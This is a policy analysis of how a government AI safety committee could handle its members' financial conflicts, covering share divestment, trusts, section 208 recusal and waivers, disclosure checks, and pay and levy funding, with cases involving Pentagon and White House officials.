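Selling gradually has little benefit once the shares can be sold freely. If the trustee sells 10,000 of the 100,000 shares each week, half are left after five weeks, and a 5% fall in the price would still cost the member $207,500. The market could easily absorb all the shares at once, so the better rule is to sell every share on the first day that the lock-up and securities law allow it. A trust that follows this rule is essentially a trading plan run by a trustee.

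The other variant is to exchange the lab shares for a broad fund. Some investment firms run exchange funds, in which people with large holdings in different companies pool their shares, and each can withdraw a mixed portfolio, usually after seven years. These don't suit a committee member well, because the lab's shares may stay in the pool and a lock-up would normally prevent the member from contributing them.

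A direct swap could work better. On the day of appointment, a bank or pension fund would take the member's shares, give the member a stake of equal value in a broad fund, and hold the shares until the lock-up ends. The lab and the banks behind its listing would have to allow the transfer, and an unlisted lab's shares would need an independent valuation. The buyer would also want a discount for the wait. At 10%, the member or the public would have to pay $830,000. The government shouldn't be the buyer, since it would then own part of a company that its committee reviews.

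The swap would end most of the conflict immediately. If the new fund had 5% of its assets in Google, and Google's shares fell 5% after the committee blocked a Google model, the member would lose only about $21,000. Members who qualify for tax deferral would need to choose a fund that meets the definition in the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Meaning of "Diversified" for Purposes of Exemption and Certificates of Divestiture* (2003). For shares under a lock-up, a swap is much better than a trust, though getting the shares released early and selling them normally would be simpler than either.

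### Mixed portfolios and index funds

Trusts are more useful for people who have many investments and only some exposure to AI. For example, a professor might own $3 million of stock in 80 companies, including a few chip makers that supply the labs. The professor could sell any lab shares and put the rest in a trust. Federal rules allow a hybrid trust, with a diversified part for most of the portfolio and a blind part for the chip makers. The chip makers' shares would still count as the professor's conflict until the trustee sold them. After a few years of trading, the professor would no longer know what the trust held. The trust document should forbid the trustee to buy lab shares.

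Most members would find it easier to sell everything and buy an index fund. The federal exemption for diversified mutual funds generally lets officials work on matters that affect the large AI companies in those funds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) defines a fund as diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on one industry, business, foreign country or US state. The test doesn't depend on the fund's holdings, so Google could grow to any share of an index fund without affecting the exemption.

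The exemption is broader than it sounds because it covers technology funds. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Sector Mutual and Exchange Traded Funds (Sector Funds)* gives a software fund as an example of a sector fund, which the exemption does not cover, but it lists a technology fund and an information technology fund as diversified, alongside an S&P 500 fund. A committee member with $8.3 million in a technology fund that had 15% of its assets in Google would indirectly own over $1.2 million of Google stock and could still vote on Google's models.

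The limits for a qualified diversified trust are much stricter because they apply to the actual holdings. Technology companies make up well over 20% of the S&P 500, so an official who directly owned the same stocks in the same proportions couldn't put them in such a trust.

A safety committee's statute should also make a fund's exemption depend on what the fund holds. It could exempt a fund only if labs together make up less than 10% of its assets, according to its latest published holdings. If the largest index funds exceed that limit, members could buy a fund that gives equal weight to 500 companies. Each company would make up about 0.2% of the fund, so a member with $8.3 million in it would have roughly $16,600 in Google.

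## Disclosure, recusal and waivers

A member whose lab shares are still under a lock-up needs to know which committee decisions to stay out of until they sell, as does a member who has sold everything but whose spouse works at a lab. For federal officials, the main rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute that bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances. The statute exempts small holdings, and the government can waive the ban in individual cases. On a committee that oversees a handful of rival labs, a strict reading can leave too few members to vote.

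### What section 208 prohibits

The text on GovInfo, the federal government's document service, has five main elements.

- *A federal official.* The statute covers officers and employees of the executive branch and independent agencies, including special government employees. It doesn't cover members of a state committee or a private regulator, so their own statute would have to copy the rule.
- *Personal and substantial participation.* Voting is only one form of this. Recommending, advising and investigating count too, so a member who drafts the questions for a lab's engineers and then abstains has already taken part.
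- *A particular matter.* The decision must focus on specific people or companies, or on a clearly defined group of them.
- *A financial interest that the matter affects.* The regulations require a close causal link between the decision and the interest, and a real rather than speculative possibility of an effect. The amount is irrelevant, and a gain counts as much as a loss.
- *Knowledge.* The official must know about the interest.

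The statute treats some other parties' interests as the official's own. It covers the interests of a spouse, minor children, a general partner, any organization the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating a future job. Unpaid roles count too, as one Pentagon official's ethics agreement, posted by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics (2025), shows.

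Recusal rules can apply to members who have never owned shares in a lab. A professor who joins the committee but stays on a university's payroll is treated as sharing the university's interests, and cannot rule on a lab if they know that the university's endowment owns part of it. A member is also treated as sharing a lab's interests once they start negotiating for a job there, though merely hoping to work there has no legal effect.

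### One lab's model or every lab's

A ruling on whether lab A may release a model is a particular matter involving specific parties. A testing standard for all frontier developers involves no specific parties, but it is still a particular matter because it focuses on what the regulations call a "discrete and identifiable class". The regulations' example of such a matter is a safety standard for trucks. A policy for every business that uses AI would affect such a large and varied group that section 208 wouldn't apply, so a member with lab shares could legally help write it.

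The one-year impartiality rule described earlier would allow an engineer who left a lab last month and sold all their shares to help write that standard, but Section 208 would bar a colleague who left five years ago and kept their shares.

How much stock an official can own without a conflict also depends on whether the matter is a ruling on one lab or a standard for all of them. The table gives the limits in 5 CFR 2640.202 as of the 2021 edition of the regulations, so drafters should check for later changes. Holdings of a spouse and minor children count toward the limits.

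| Type of decision | Most stock an official can own and still take part | Anthropic shares at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on one lab, where the official owns shares in that lab | $15,000 in all affected companies together | 180 |
| Ruling on one lab, where the official owns shares only in other companies it affects | $25,000 in all affected companies together | 301 |
| Standard for all labs | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies together | 301 |

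These exemptions cover only publicly traded stock. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, a former employee who sat on a federal committee and held ten Anthropic shares, worth $830 at the offer price, would have had to sell them or get a waiver before voting on one of the company's models. Once the shares were trading, the same person could vote without doing either. A former OpenAI employee with $830 of its stock would still have to sell or get a waiver before voting on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI is unlisted. The distinction has some logic, since an unlisted share has no reliable price.

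Listing helps very few former lab employees, as most hold far more than 180 shares. A rise in the share price can also disqualify a member whose holding is just under the limits. At $83 a share, a member with 180 shares owns $14,940 of stock and can vote. At the $97.17 closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, the same shares were worth $17,491, which would have disqualified the member. A safety committee could reasonably drop the exemption for lab shares, since somebody with 180 of them can sell, and keep it for shares in suppliers such as chip makers.

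Another exemption lets special government employees on advisory committees work on general standards that affect their outside employer only as one of a class. A lab researcher could therefore advise on a rule for all labs, but few researchers would qualify, because the exemption doesn't cover anyone who owns the lab's stock.

### When a rival's shares count

Suppose a safety committee has nine members and a quorum of five. Two members hold shares in lab A, two in lab B and one in lab C, all above the exemption limits. These five used to work at the labs. The other four have no shares and no lab experience. The table shows how many members can vote, with the number who have lab experience in parentheses.

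| Matter before the committee | Members step aside only for their own lab | A stake in a competitor also disqualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 7 (3) | 4 (0) |
| Lab B's model | 7 (3) | 4 (0) |
| Lab C's model | 8 (4) | 4 (0) |
| A fourth lab's model | 9 (5) | 4 (0) |
| A standard for all labs | 4 (0) | 4 (0) |

If members recuse themselves only from decisions about a lab in which they hold shares, the committee can judge any single model. It can't adopt a standard for all labs, because that would affect every lab in which members hold shares. If holding shares in a competitor also requires recusal, the committee can't do anything. Recused experts can't even advise the remaining members, since explaining a test result to them would count as participation.

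Reducing the quorum to four would make the decisions legal, but they would be made by four people who have never worked at a lab, and three of them could block a model. If one shareholder sells instead, the committee has exactly the five members it needs for a quorum. Only one of them has worked at a lab, and the committee loses its quorum whenever one of the five is ill. If all five shareholders sell, the problem is solved. The need to keep both a quorum and lab experience is the best reason to make members sell their shares, and to use recusal only until they do.

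Federal law already recognizes that a stake in a competitor can be a conflict, or the $25,000 limit for companies that aren't parties to a matter would hardly be necessary. But it isn't clear when a decision's effect on a competitor is predictable enough to create a conflict. If blocking lab A's model sent its customers to lab B and raised lab B's share price by just 1%, a member with $8.3 million in lab B would gain $83,000. But the decision might instead convince investors that the committee will block everyone's models, and lab B's shares would fall. A member could argue that this makes the effect unpredictable. That argument seems weak when so few labs compete for the same customers, but a member shouldn't have to risk prosecution to test it. The committee's statute should disqualify members who own shares in any lab from every lab's matters.

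In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper about the private assessors that several new laws and bills rely on, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues endorse the narrower approach, under which evaluators step aside if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in the company under evaluation. That would let an evaluator with shares in lab B assess lab A. The gap matters less in their system because a separate fund administrator assigns each evaluation to one of several organizations and has to consider conflicts of interest when choosing. It matters more for a nine-member committee, which can't send a case to another committee.

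### Emil Michael's stakes in AI companies

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in May 2025. He later negotiated with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over how the military could use the company's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Lazarus reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (2026) that Michael and other officials wanted the models available for "all lawful purposes".

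Two rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, accepted that condition, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in late February 2026. Michael contacted OpenAI after the talks failed, and the Pentagon also turned to xAI (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's loss therefore gave its competitors a fairly direct opportunity.

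Michael had owned part of one of them. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives this sequence, based on ethics filings:

- In March 2025, Michael disclosed an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million.
- In July 2025, the Pentagon chose xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools for the military.
- On December 18, the Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate of divestiture for the stake.
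- On December 22, the Pentagon announced another agreement with xAI.
- On January 9, 2026, Michael sold the stake for $5 million to $25 million.

Michael sold his xAI shares about seven weeks before the Pentagon publicly broke with Anthropic. He owned them during two Pentagon deals with xAI, but it is less clear whether he owned them during the early disagreements with Anthropic. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official keep AI stock while working on AI. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Michael fully complied with all ethics laws.

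Michael's ethics agreement required Michael to sell shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and NVIDIA within 90 days of confirmation. It didn't name xAI, so that stake fell under Michael's general promise to stay out of matters that would affect any financial interest. The agreement named Perplexity, an AI search company, and let Michael keep its stock subject to the same kind of recusal. The Perplexity stake was worth $2 million to $10 million, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*, which credits the news site The Lever with finding it. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* argues that such investments may give Michael a financial reason to steer contracts toward certain companies.

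Perplexity competes with Anthropic for some customers but also sells access to Anthropic's models, so harm to Anthropic could help or hurt Perplexity. An ethics lawyer could honestly conclude that the effect was too uncertain to require recusal, even though a reporter could fairly call Perplexity a rival. A committee that bans its members from owning shares in any lab avoids most of these arguments, but it still has to decide which companies count as labs. The question still matters for Michael, who by October 2026 sat on President Trump's "super intelligence" task force, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

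### Two kinds of waiver

A government can also restore a quorum by permitting members to vote despite a conflict. Section 208 has two main waivers, with very different tests.

To grant a waiver under section 208(b)(1), the official who appointed the member must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the member's work. The member must disclose the interest in full and get the decision in writing before taking part. Under the regulations, the official is to consider the interest's dollar value, its value relative to the member's wealth, how much discretion the member has, and how sensitive the matter is.

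In the nine-member example, suppose the member with shares in lab C owns $166,000 worth and has total wealth of $5 million. The stake is 3.3% of the member's wealth, so a waiver is at least arguable. With the waiver, five members could vote on lab A's model, one of them with lab experience. No official could honestly justify a waiver for a member with $8.3 million in shares and little else. Oddly, though, a billionaire with the same $8.3 million in shares might get one, because the stake would be less than 1% of their wealth.

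Section 208(b)(3) allows waivers for special government employees on federal advisory committees. The appointing official reviews the person's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The official can consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without a conflict. A member could get this waiver even if their stake is too large for a waiver under section 208(b)(1).

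A committee that can block a model is not advisory, so its members probably couldn't use the (b)(3) waiver unless Congress extended it to them. There is a good case for extending it, since the need for scarce experts is the main reason to accept any conflict. But copying the test unchanged would be dangerous. In a field with perhaps a hundred fully eligible candidates, an official could nearly always say that no similar expert was available, and waivers would become routine.

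A better waiver rule would require the official to name the missing skill, list the people they approached, and explain why the member couldn't sell the shares first. The waiver could let the member explain evidence to the committee but not vote, which would keep most of the expertise and remove most of the influence. It should expire when the lock-up on the shares ends. The Food and Drug Administration has used waivers on its advisory committees for decades, so there is evidence on how experts with conflicts of interest vote.

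Agencies have to release both kinds of waiver on request, with some redactions. A safety committee should publish each waiver before the meeting it covers, because a waiver that becomes public after the vote gives the lab, or its critics, a reason to attack the decision.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, serving as a special government employee while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures. In March 2025 the White House counsel issued a waiver that let him work on cryptocurrency policy despite some investments he still held. According to the waiver, he and the firm had sold over $200 million of crypto-related holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. A second waiver, later in 2025, covered AI. Both relied on the (b)(1) test, and the White House concluded that his remaining holdings were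 not substantial enough to affect his work.

In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The waivers didn't give the value of the stakes he kept, and the public couldn't tell when he made some of his sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Sacks was guiding national crypto policy while leading a firm that invested in crypto.

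Sacks's spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him to sell stakes in some types of AI company but not others, and that government service had cost him money. The White House said it valued his knowledge of the industry.

The sales were large and deserve some weight. Like Hogarth, Sacks had many stakes in private start-ups that would have been hard to sell. The count of 449 is weaker evidence than it seems, because "ties to AI" now describes most software companies, and a small stake in a scheduling app has little to do with frontier models. The missing values are a much stronger objection, because the test is whether an interest is substantial, and nobody outside the White House could judge that without knowing what the interest was worth. The counsel who made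 the finding also worked for the president who wanted Sacks in the job.

A safety committee can fix both problems fairly easily. Its statute could require every waiver to state the value of the interest, and could assign waiver decisions to an ethics office outside both the committee and the department that appoints its members. That office shouldn't call a stake insubstantial if it can't value it.

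### Who checks the disclosures

These rules all depend on members reporting their interests accurately, and the federal system takes much of what they report on trust. For example, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, certifies in his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) that his statements are true and complete. An agency ethics official then gives an opinion "on the basis of information" in the report. The official may spot a conflict or ask about a strange entry, but doesn't normally see the brokerage accounts. Senate-confirmed officials also certify that they have carried out their ethics agreements, and the U.S. Office of Government Ethics posts the certification online.

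Public posting lets outsiders do some of the checking. The Lever found Michael's Perplexity shares by reading a public filing. ProPublica's searchable collection of thousands of Trump administration ethics documents includes *Michael Obadal*, a page on an Army nominee. But many part-time officials file a confidential form, because the public one generally applies only to senior people who serve more than 60 days in a year. Unless the statute requires public reports from every member, journalists might never see the interests of the experts with the closest ties to labs.

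The federal forms also use wide ranges, including one from just over $5 million to $25 million. At the offer price, a member with 100,000 Anthropic shares and a member with 300,000 would tick the same box, even though a fall in the price would cost the second three times as much as the first. A safety committee should ask on its form for the number of shares, options and promised shares.

Reports of trades can arrive too late to be useful. The husband of Representative Lisa McClain, a senior House Republican, bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of private xAI stock on December 15, 2025, and McClain disclosed it on January 7, according to Sludge (2026). Between those dates, the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI. Section 208 doesn't cover members of Congress, and Sludge's report doesn't show that McClain knew about the agreement in advance. But a safety committee with a week to judge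 a model can't wait 23 days to learn what its members own. Committee members should update their declarations whenever they trade and confirm them before each case.

Medicine has a better way to catch omissions, because it doesn't have to rely on experts' memory or honesty. Since 2013 drug and device companies have had to report their payments to American doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. In 2018 ProPublica and the *New York Times* used it to show that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had left millions of dollars in industry ties out of dozens of journal articles. Baselga resigned within days.

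Each AI lab could report to the committee every quarter what equity, fees, grants, compute credits and access contracts it had given to members, their households and their employers. The committee's staff would compare these reports with the members' own disclosures. This wouldn't find shares that a member bought through a fund or from another investor, so staff should also check the brokerage statements of a few members each year.

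Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for verification organizations. A public or independent body would periodically review each organization's conflict controls and inspect a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. Small organizations could use conflict declarations instead of hiring a compliance team. Members of the committee that assigns the evaluations would serve fixed terms and follow their own disclosure and recusal rules. Companies could challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict or a missing qualification. A lab should have the same right to challenge a safety committee member, with a short deadline so that it can't use the challenge to delay a decision.

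### Penalties

Violating section 208 can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful. The government can instead seek a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation (before any adjustment for inflation) or the amount the person received for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater. Lying on a disclosure form is a separate crime.

Prosecutors rarely use the statute. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. That could mean officials mostly obey the law, since ethics lawyers spend a good deal of time helping them avoid violations. It could also mean that violations are hard to detect and that prosecutors don't want to argue about whether an effect was direct and predictable.

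For the most valuable holdings, the civil penalty is too small to deter anyone by itself. A member with 100,000 Anthropic shares could save $415,000 by preventing a 5% fall in the price, which is more than eight times the maximum fixed penalty. The committee needs sanctions it can apply without a prosecutor. It could remove a member for deliberate concealment and make them pay back any gain or avoided loss. If the member's vote decided a case, the other members should vote again, but the original decision should stand in the meantime. Otherwise a lab could get a blocked model released by exposing a conflict on the committee.

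### Whether disclosure changes behavior

Disclosure can affect both the person who discloses and the people who hear it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly from a distance. Advisers who got a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and some of their volunteers learned how they were paid.

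Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, or they may have felt free to exaggerate because the volunteers had been warned.

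Listeners can also feel pressure to go along with a conflicted adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow it, partly because rejecting it would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The effect was weaker when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

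In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, the prospect of disclosure led them to avoid one, and their advice became less biased. Disclosure therefore seems to work better as a reason to get rid of a conflict than as a warning about one that remains.

These were mostly short experiments with strangers and small sums. Committee members work together for years, know the subject and can check each other's reasoning, so they may discount a colleague's advice more accurately than the volunteers did. But because they have to keep working together, they may also find it harder to tell a colleague that they don't believe the advice. The experiments at least suggest some simple precautions. A staff member, not the person concerned, should read out any ties at the start of a case. Members should record a preliminary view in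 private before hearing from a colleague with a waiver, and be able to change their vote until the decision is final.

Political and ideological ties are harder to disclose on a form than financial ones. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that researchers still need to work out how to identify and contain the other kinds. They also cite a concern that many evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with lab staff. A committee could ask members to list their public positions on a model or safety method, but it shouldn't disqualify them for having opinions, because nearly everyone who understands the subject has some. It can reasonably ask a member to step aside if they publicly promised to approve or block a particular model before seeing the evidence.

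## Paying enough to recruit people who give up lab equity

Someone who leaves a lab for a safety committee may have to sell shares, give up unvested awards and take a lower salary. A legislature can't control what lab shares are worth, but it sets the salary. Congress already lets some American regulators pay far more than ordinary agencies do.

### What governments and labs pay

Most federal staff are on the General Schedule, a set of pay grades with a national ceiling, shown in the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management publishes higher scales for senior scientists in *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) and for top officials in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Congress lets the financial regulators set their own scales, such as the one in the SEC's *Compensation Overview*. It gave even more freedom to the Public Company Accounting Oversight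 Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that regulates auditors. But the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has just cut board members' pay by 42%, according to *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026).

The table's lab figures are Ganz and Koch's median for Anthropic engineers and an average for OpenAI that Fortune (2026) took from the *Wall Street Journal*. The British and EU figures are approximate and come from recruitment notices.

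| Employer or scale | Annual pay | Year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, technical specialist on a contract | From about €48,000, before allowances | 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute, researcher | About £65,000 to £145,000 | 2025 |
| US General Schedule | Up to $197,200 | 2026 |
| US senior scientific and technical posts | $151,661 to $228,000 | 2026 |
| Top of the US Executive Schedule | $253,100 | 2026 |
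| SEC staff | Up to $289,400 | 2025 |
| SEC senior officers | Up to $318,642 | 2025 |
| PCAOB board members | About $317,000, down from $546,891 | 2026 |
| Anthropic engineer, median including equity | About $557,000 | 2026 |
| OpenAI employee, average stock pay alone | $1.5 million | 2025 |

The OpenAI figure is an average, which a few very large awards can raise, and it excludes salary, which can also be very high. Visa filings list two technical jobs at Anthropic with base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026), though the two people's seniority isn't clear from the job title.

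Agencies can exceed normal federal pay limits through *critical position pay*, which is for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise. Since August 2026, they have been able to request up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and OPM's director can approve more without asking the president, as Kupor (2026) explains in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*. In May, President Trump approved pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 jobs in national security investment. The law allows 800 critical positions at a time. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) lists only 65 authorized positions in 2025, 25 of them filled, so a safety committee could fit under the limit.

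However, critical pay is a poor choice for the members themselves. OPM reviews each position annually, and employees can't appeal a pay cut if they knew from the start that the rate was temporary. An administration that disliked a member's vote could cut that member's salary from $400,000 to $197,200. The committee's statute should instead set a separate pay scale and fix each member's salary for the whole term.

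### What one recruit gives up

A recruit can lose money through a lower salary, unvested equity that the lab cancels, and missed growth in the value of shares they had to sell. Suppose an engineer joins the committee for four years at a salary of $197,200. The lab paid $277,200 in cash, about the midpoint of what Ganz and Koch's figures imply for Anthropic engineers. The engineer sells 100,000 old shares at $83, for $8.3 million, and puts the money in a fund that grows 5% a year. The lab also cancels 50,000 unvested RSUs, all of which would have vested during the term.

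The table shows the loss at the end of the term for three possible paths of the lab's share price. It leaves out tax and any new awards from the lab, and assumes the engineer would have kept every share.

| Cost after four years | Lab's shares lose half their value | Lab's shares grow 5% a year | Lab's shares grow 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower salary | $0.32 million | $0.32 million | $0.32 million |
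| Canceled RSUs | $2.08 million | $5.04 million | $7.26 million |
| Lost growth on shares sold | Gain of $5.94 million | None | $4.43 million |
| Total | Gain of $3.54 million | Cost of $5.36 million | Cost of $12.01 million |

In the middle column, the lower salary accounts for only 6% of the loss. Paying the engineer as much as a PCAOB board member would more than close the salary gap but barely reduce the total loss.

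The government has little reason to compensate anyone for growth in the shares after they are sold. The engineer received full value for the shares and no longer bears the risk that they will collapse. But the forced sale affects who applies, since it puts off people who expect their lab's shares to soar but not people who think the shares are overpriced. The government has more reason to compensate the engineer for the canceled RSUs, because the engineer gets nothing for them. Replacing them in the middle case would cost the public about $1.26 million a year for one member.

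### What the whole committee would cost

Half of lab pay could be $278,500 or $900,000, depending on the figures used. The lower amount is half of the median Anthropic engineer's pay, and is less than an SEC senior officer can earn. The higher amount is half of $1.8 million, the sum of average stock pay at OpenAI and an assumed salary of $300,000. The estimate below uses the lower amount for technical staff and the higher one for members, who would be more senior.

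The estimate assumes nine full-time members, 40 technical staff, and benefits that add 35% to pay. The ordinary pay rate for staff is near the middle of grade 14 in the Dallas area, and the financial-regulator rate is an assumed figure below the SEC's pay ceiling.

| | Ordinary public pay | Financial-regulator pay | Half of lab pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | $197,200 | $317,000 | $900,000 |
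| Each technical employee | $155,000 | $250,000 | $278,500 |
| Annual total with benefits | $10.8 million | $17.4 million | $26.0 million |

These totals exclude offices, lawyers, computing power for tests and any paid leave after members finish serving. Compensating all nine members for canceled RSUs, at the rate in the example, would add $11.3 million a year.

If five labs split the $26.0 million equally through a levy, each would pay $5.2 million. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the threshold for the heavier review in the FRONTIER Act. A government could therefore afford to pay members very well. Political opposition would be a harder problem, because a committee member on $900,000 would earn more than twice as much as the president.

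### Whether a levy makes the committee dependent on labs

A levy differs from a lab's voluntary payment because the lab can't withhold it when the committee blocks a model. But if the levy were a fee for each model the committee approved, the committee would lose income whenever it rejected one. A charge based on revenue avoids this because labs owe it whatever the committee decides. The treasury should collect the money so that no committee member or employee has to ask a lab for it.

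If only five labs fund the committee equally and one stops developing frontier models, the committee loses a fifth of its budget. Members might therefore hesitate over a decision that could drive a struggling lab out of frontier development. A statute could fix the committee's total budget for several years and require the remaining labs to cover any shortfall, though they would certainly object.

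The PCAOB will raise $306.0 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026 through a levy, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). Listed companies pay most of the levy and brokers pay the rest, so little of the money comes directly from the audit firms that the board inspects. With a levy on labs, the money would come directly from the companies being overseen.

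The levy also didn't protect the board's salaries. The SEC approves the board's budget, and in January it cut the levy by 18.4% and also cut members' pay. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the lower salaries fit "the ethos of public service." Ho expects the new board to be more moderate and to reflect more of the auditing profession's views. There may be good reasons to spend less on the board, but the episode suggests that whoever controls a levy-funded committee's budget is a greater threat to it than the companies that pay the levy. A safety committee's levy and salaries should therefore be set in its statute, so that changing them requires a vote of the legislature.

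### Whether higher pay attracts better people

The best-known evidence comes from Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi's *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013). In 2011 Mexico's federal government was hiring about 350 community development agents to work in poor municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a wage of either 3,750 pesos a month (about $300 at the time) or 5,000. Applicants then took a screening exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation.

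The higher wage attracted abler applicants, who on average scored higher on the intelligence test and had earned more in previous jobs. They also scored at least as well on the motivation questions as applicants at the low-wage sites, despite the common worry that high pay brings in people who care less about public service. The higher wage also raised the share of people who accepted a job offer by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 43%.

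Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) found a less encouraging result in Uganda. A charity was recruiting village health promoters, a new kind of job, and Deserranno varied what candidates heard about likely earnings. The prospect of higher earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated candidates, who tended to stay longer and perform better. Candidates seem to have inferred the job's purpose from the pay. The result might apply to a safety committee, which would also be new. However, most AI researchers will have read a good deal about a committee that can block frontier models, so they are less likely to infer its purpose from the salary.

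Neither experiment gives much evidence about whether someone would give up $5 million in equity. In Mexico, both wages were within the range applicants could earn elsewhere, and the higher was a third above the lower. Even the most generous public salary would be far below what many lab researchers earn. The Mexican experiment also measured motivation with a questionnaire, which wouldn't detect loyalty to a former employer.

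The results apply better to candidates who don't work at labs. In the earlier estimate of the candidate pool, about 90 of the 110 people who passed every exclusion were evaluators, government researchers or academics. For many of them, a salary of $317,000 would be a large raise. It might also persuade some not to join a lab.

### Recruits who don't need the money

Some people argue that governments should stop trying to compete on pay and instead recruit people who want the job for other reasons. Members of a safety committee, for example, would see unreleased models from every frontier lab, which no lab's own staff can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a federal recruitment program discussed below, suggests that evaluating AI for the government could attract top people because they usually can't get this experience elsewhere.

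A sense of mission can also lead people to give up equity. Collin Burns reportedly gave up Anthropic equity for a federal post, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth so he could criticize OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI work for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they wouldn't be happy about it. People who could honestly accept that outcome would make good committee members, but there may not be many.

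Shorter terms reduce only part of a member's financial loss. Serving two years instead of four halves the salary loss and limits the equity growth a member misses, but a person who resigns from a lab loses all their unvested RSUs however long they serve.

The committee could also look for people who are already rich. Successful executives often enter public service late in their careers. The new chair of the PCAOB, Demetrios Logothetis, for example, is a retired partner of the accounting firm EY. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, an estimated 598 of its employees, not counting the founders, each held equity worth at least $100 million.

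Members of a committee made up of such people would owe their fortunes to the industry even after selling every share. Most would be early employees, who may have moved into management years ago, while the people who trained the latest models would still be waiting for their awards to vest. The committee would also lack academics who have a mortgage and no lab shares. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the PCAOB, thought lower pay would usefully discourage applicants who mainly wanted a high salary, but might also make it hard for qualified people with a sincere interest to accept the job (Ho).

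Goelzer was more worried about senior staff, who do much of the daily work and are more likely to leave if their pay falls. A safety committee with a limited budget should probably also worry about them first. Members can retire on their lab shares after one term, but the committee needs technical staff who stay long enough to learn how each lab works. In the estimate above, moving all 40 staff from ordinary pay to regulator pay costs about $5.1 million a year, including benefits.

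### Ways around the pay caps

Special hiring authorities mainly save time. The Commerce Department (2026) uses one called Schedule A(r) to hire federal technology fellows. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, and Schedule A lets agencies skip steps such as ranking every applicant. The Institute for Law & AI says a security clearance can still take two to six months or longer, and recommends letting people start on an interim clearance. That would help any committee that needs Top Secret clearances, such as Warner's proposed AI Risk Board.

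Part-time service lets experts keep another income. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would house Warner's board, pays outside experts up to $629.84 a day, according to its *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). At that rate, a special government employee who worked the full 130 days would earn about $82,000. This could suit a professor, but someone without a university job would need other work, and the labs are the obvious clients for an AI expert.

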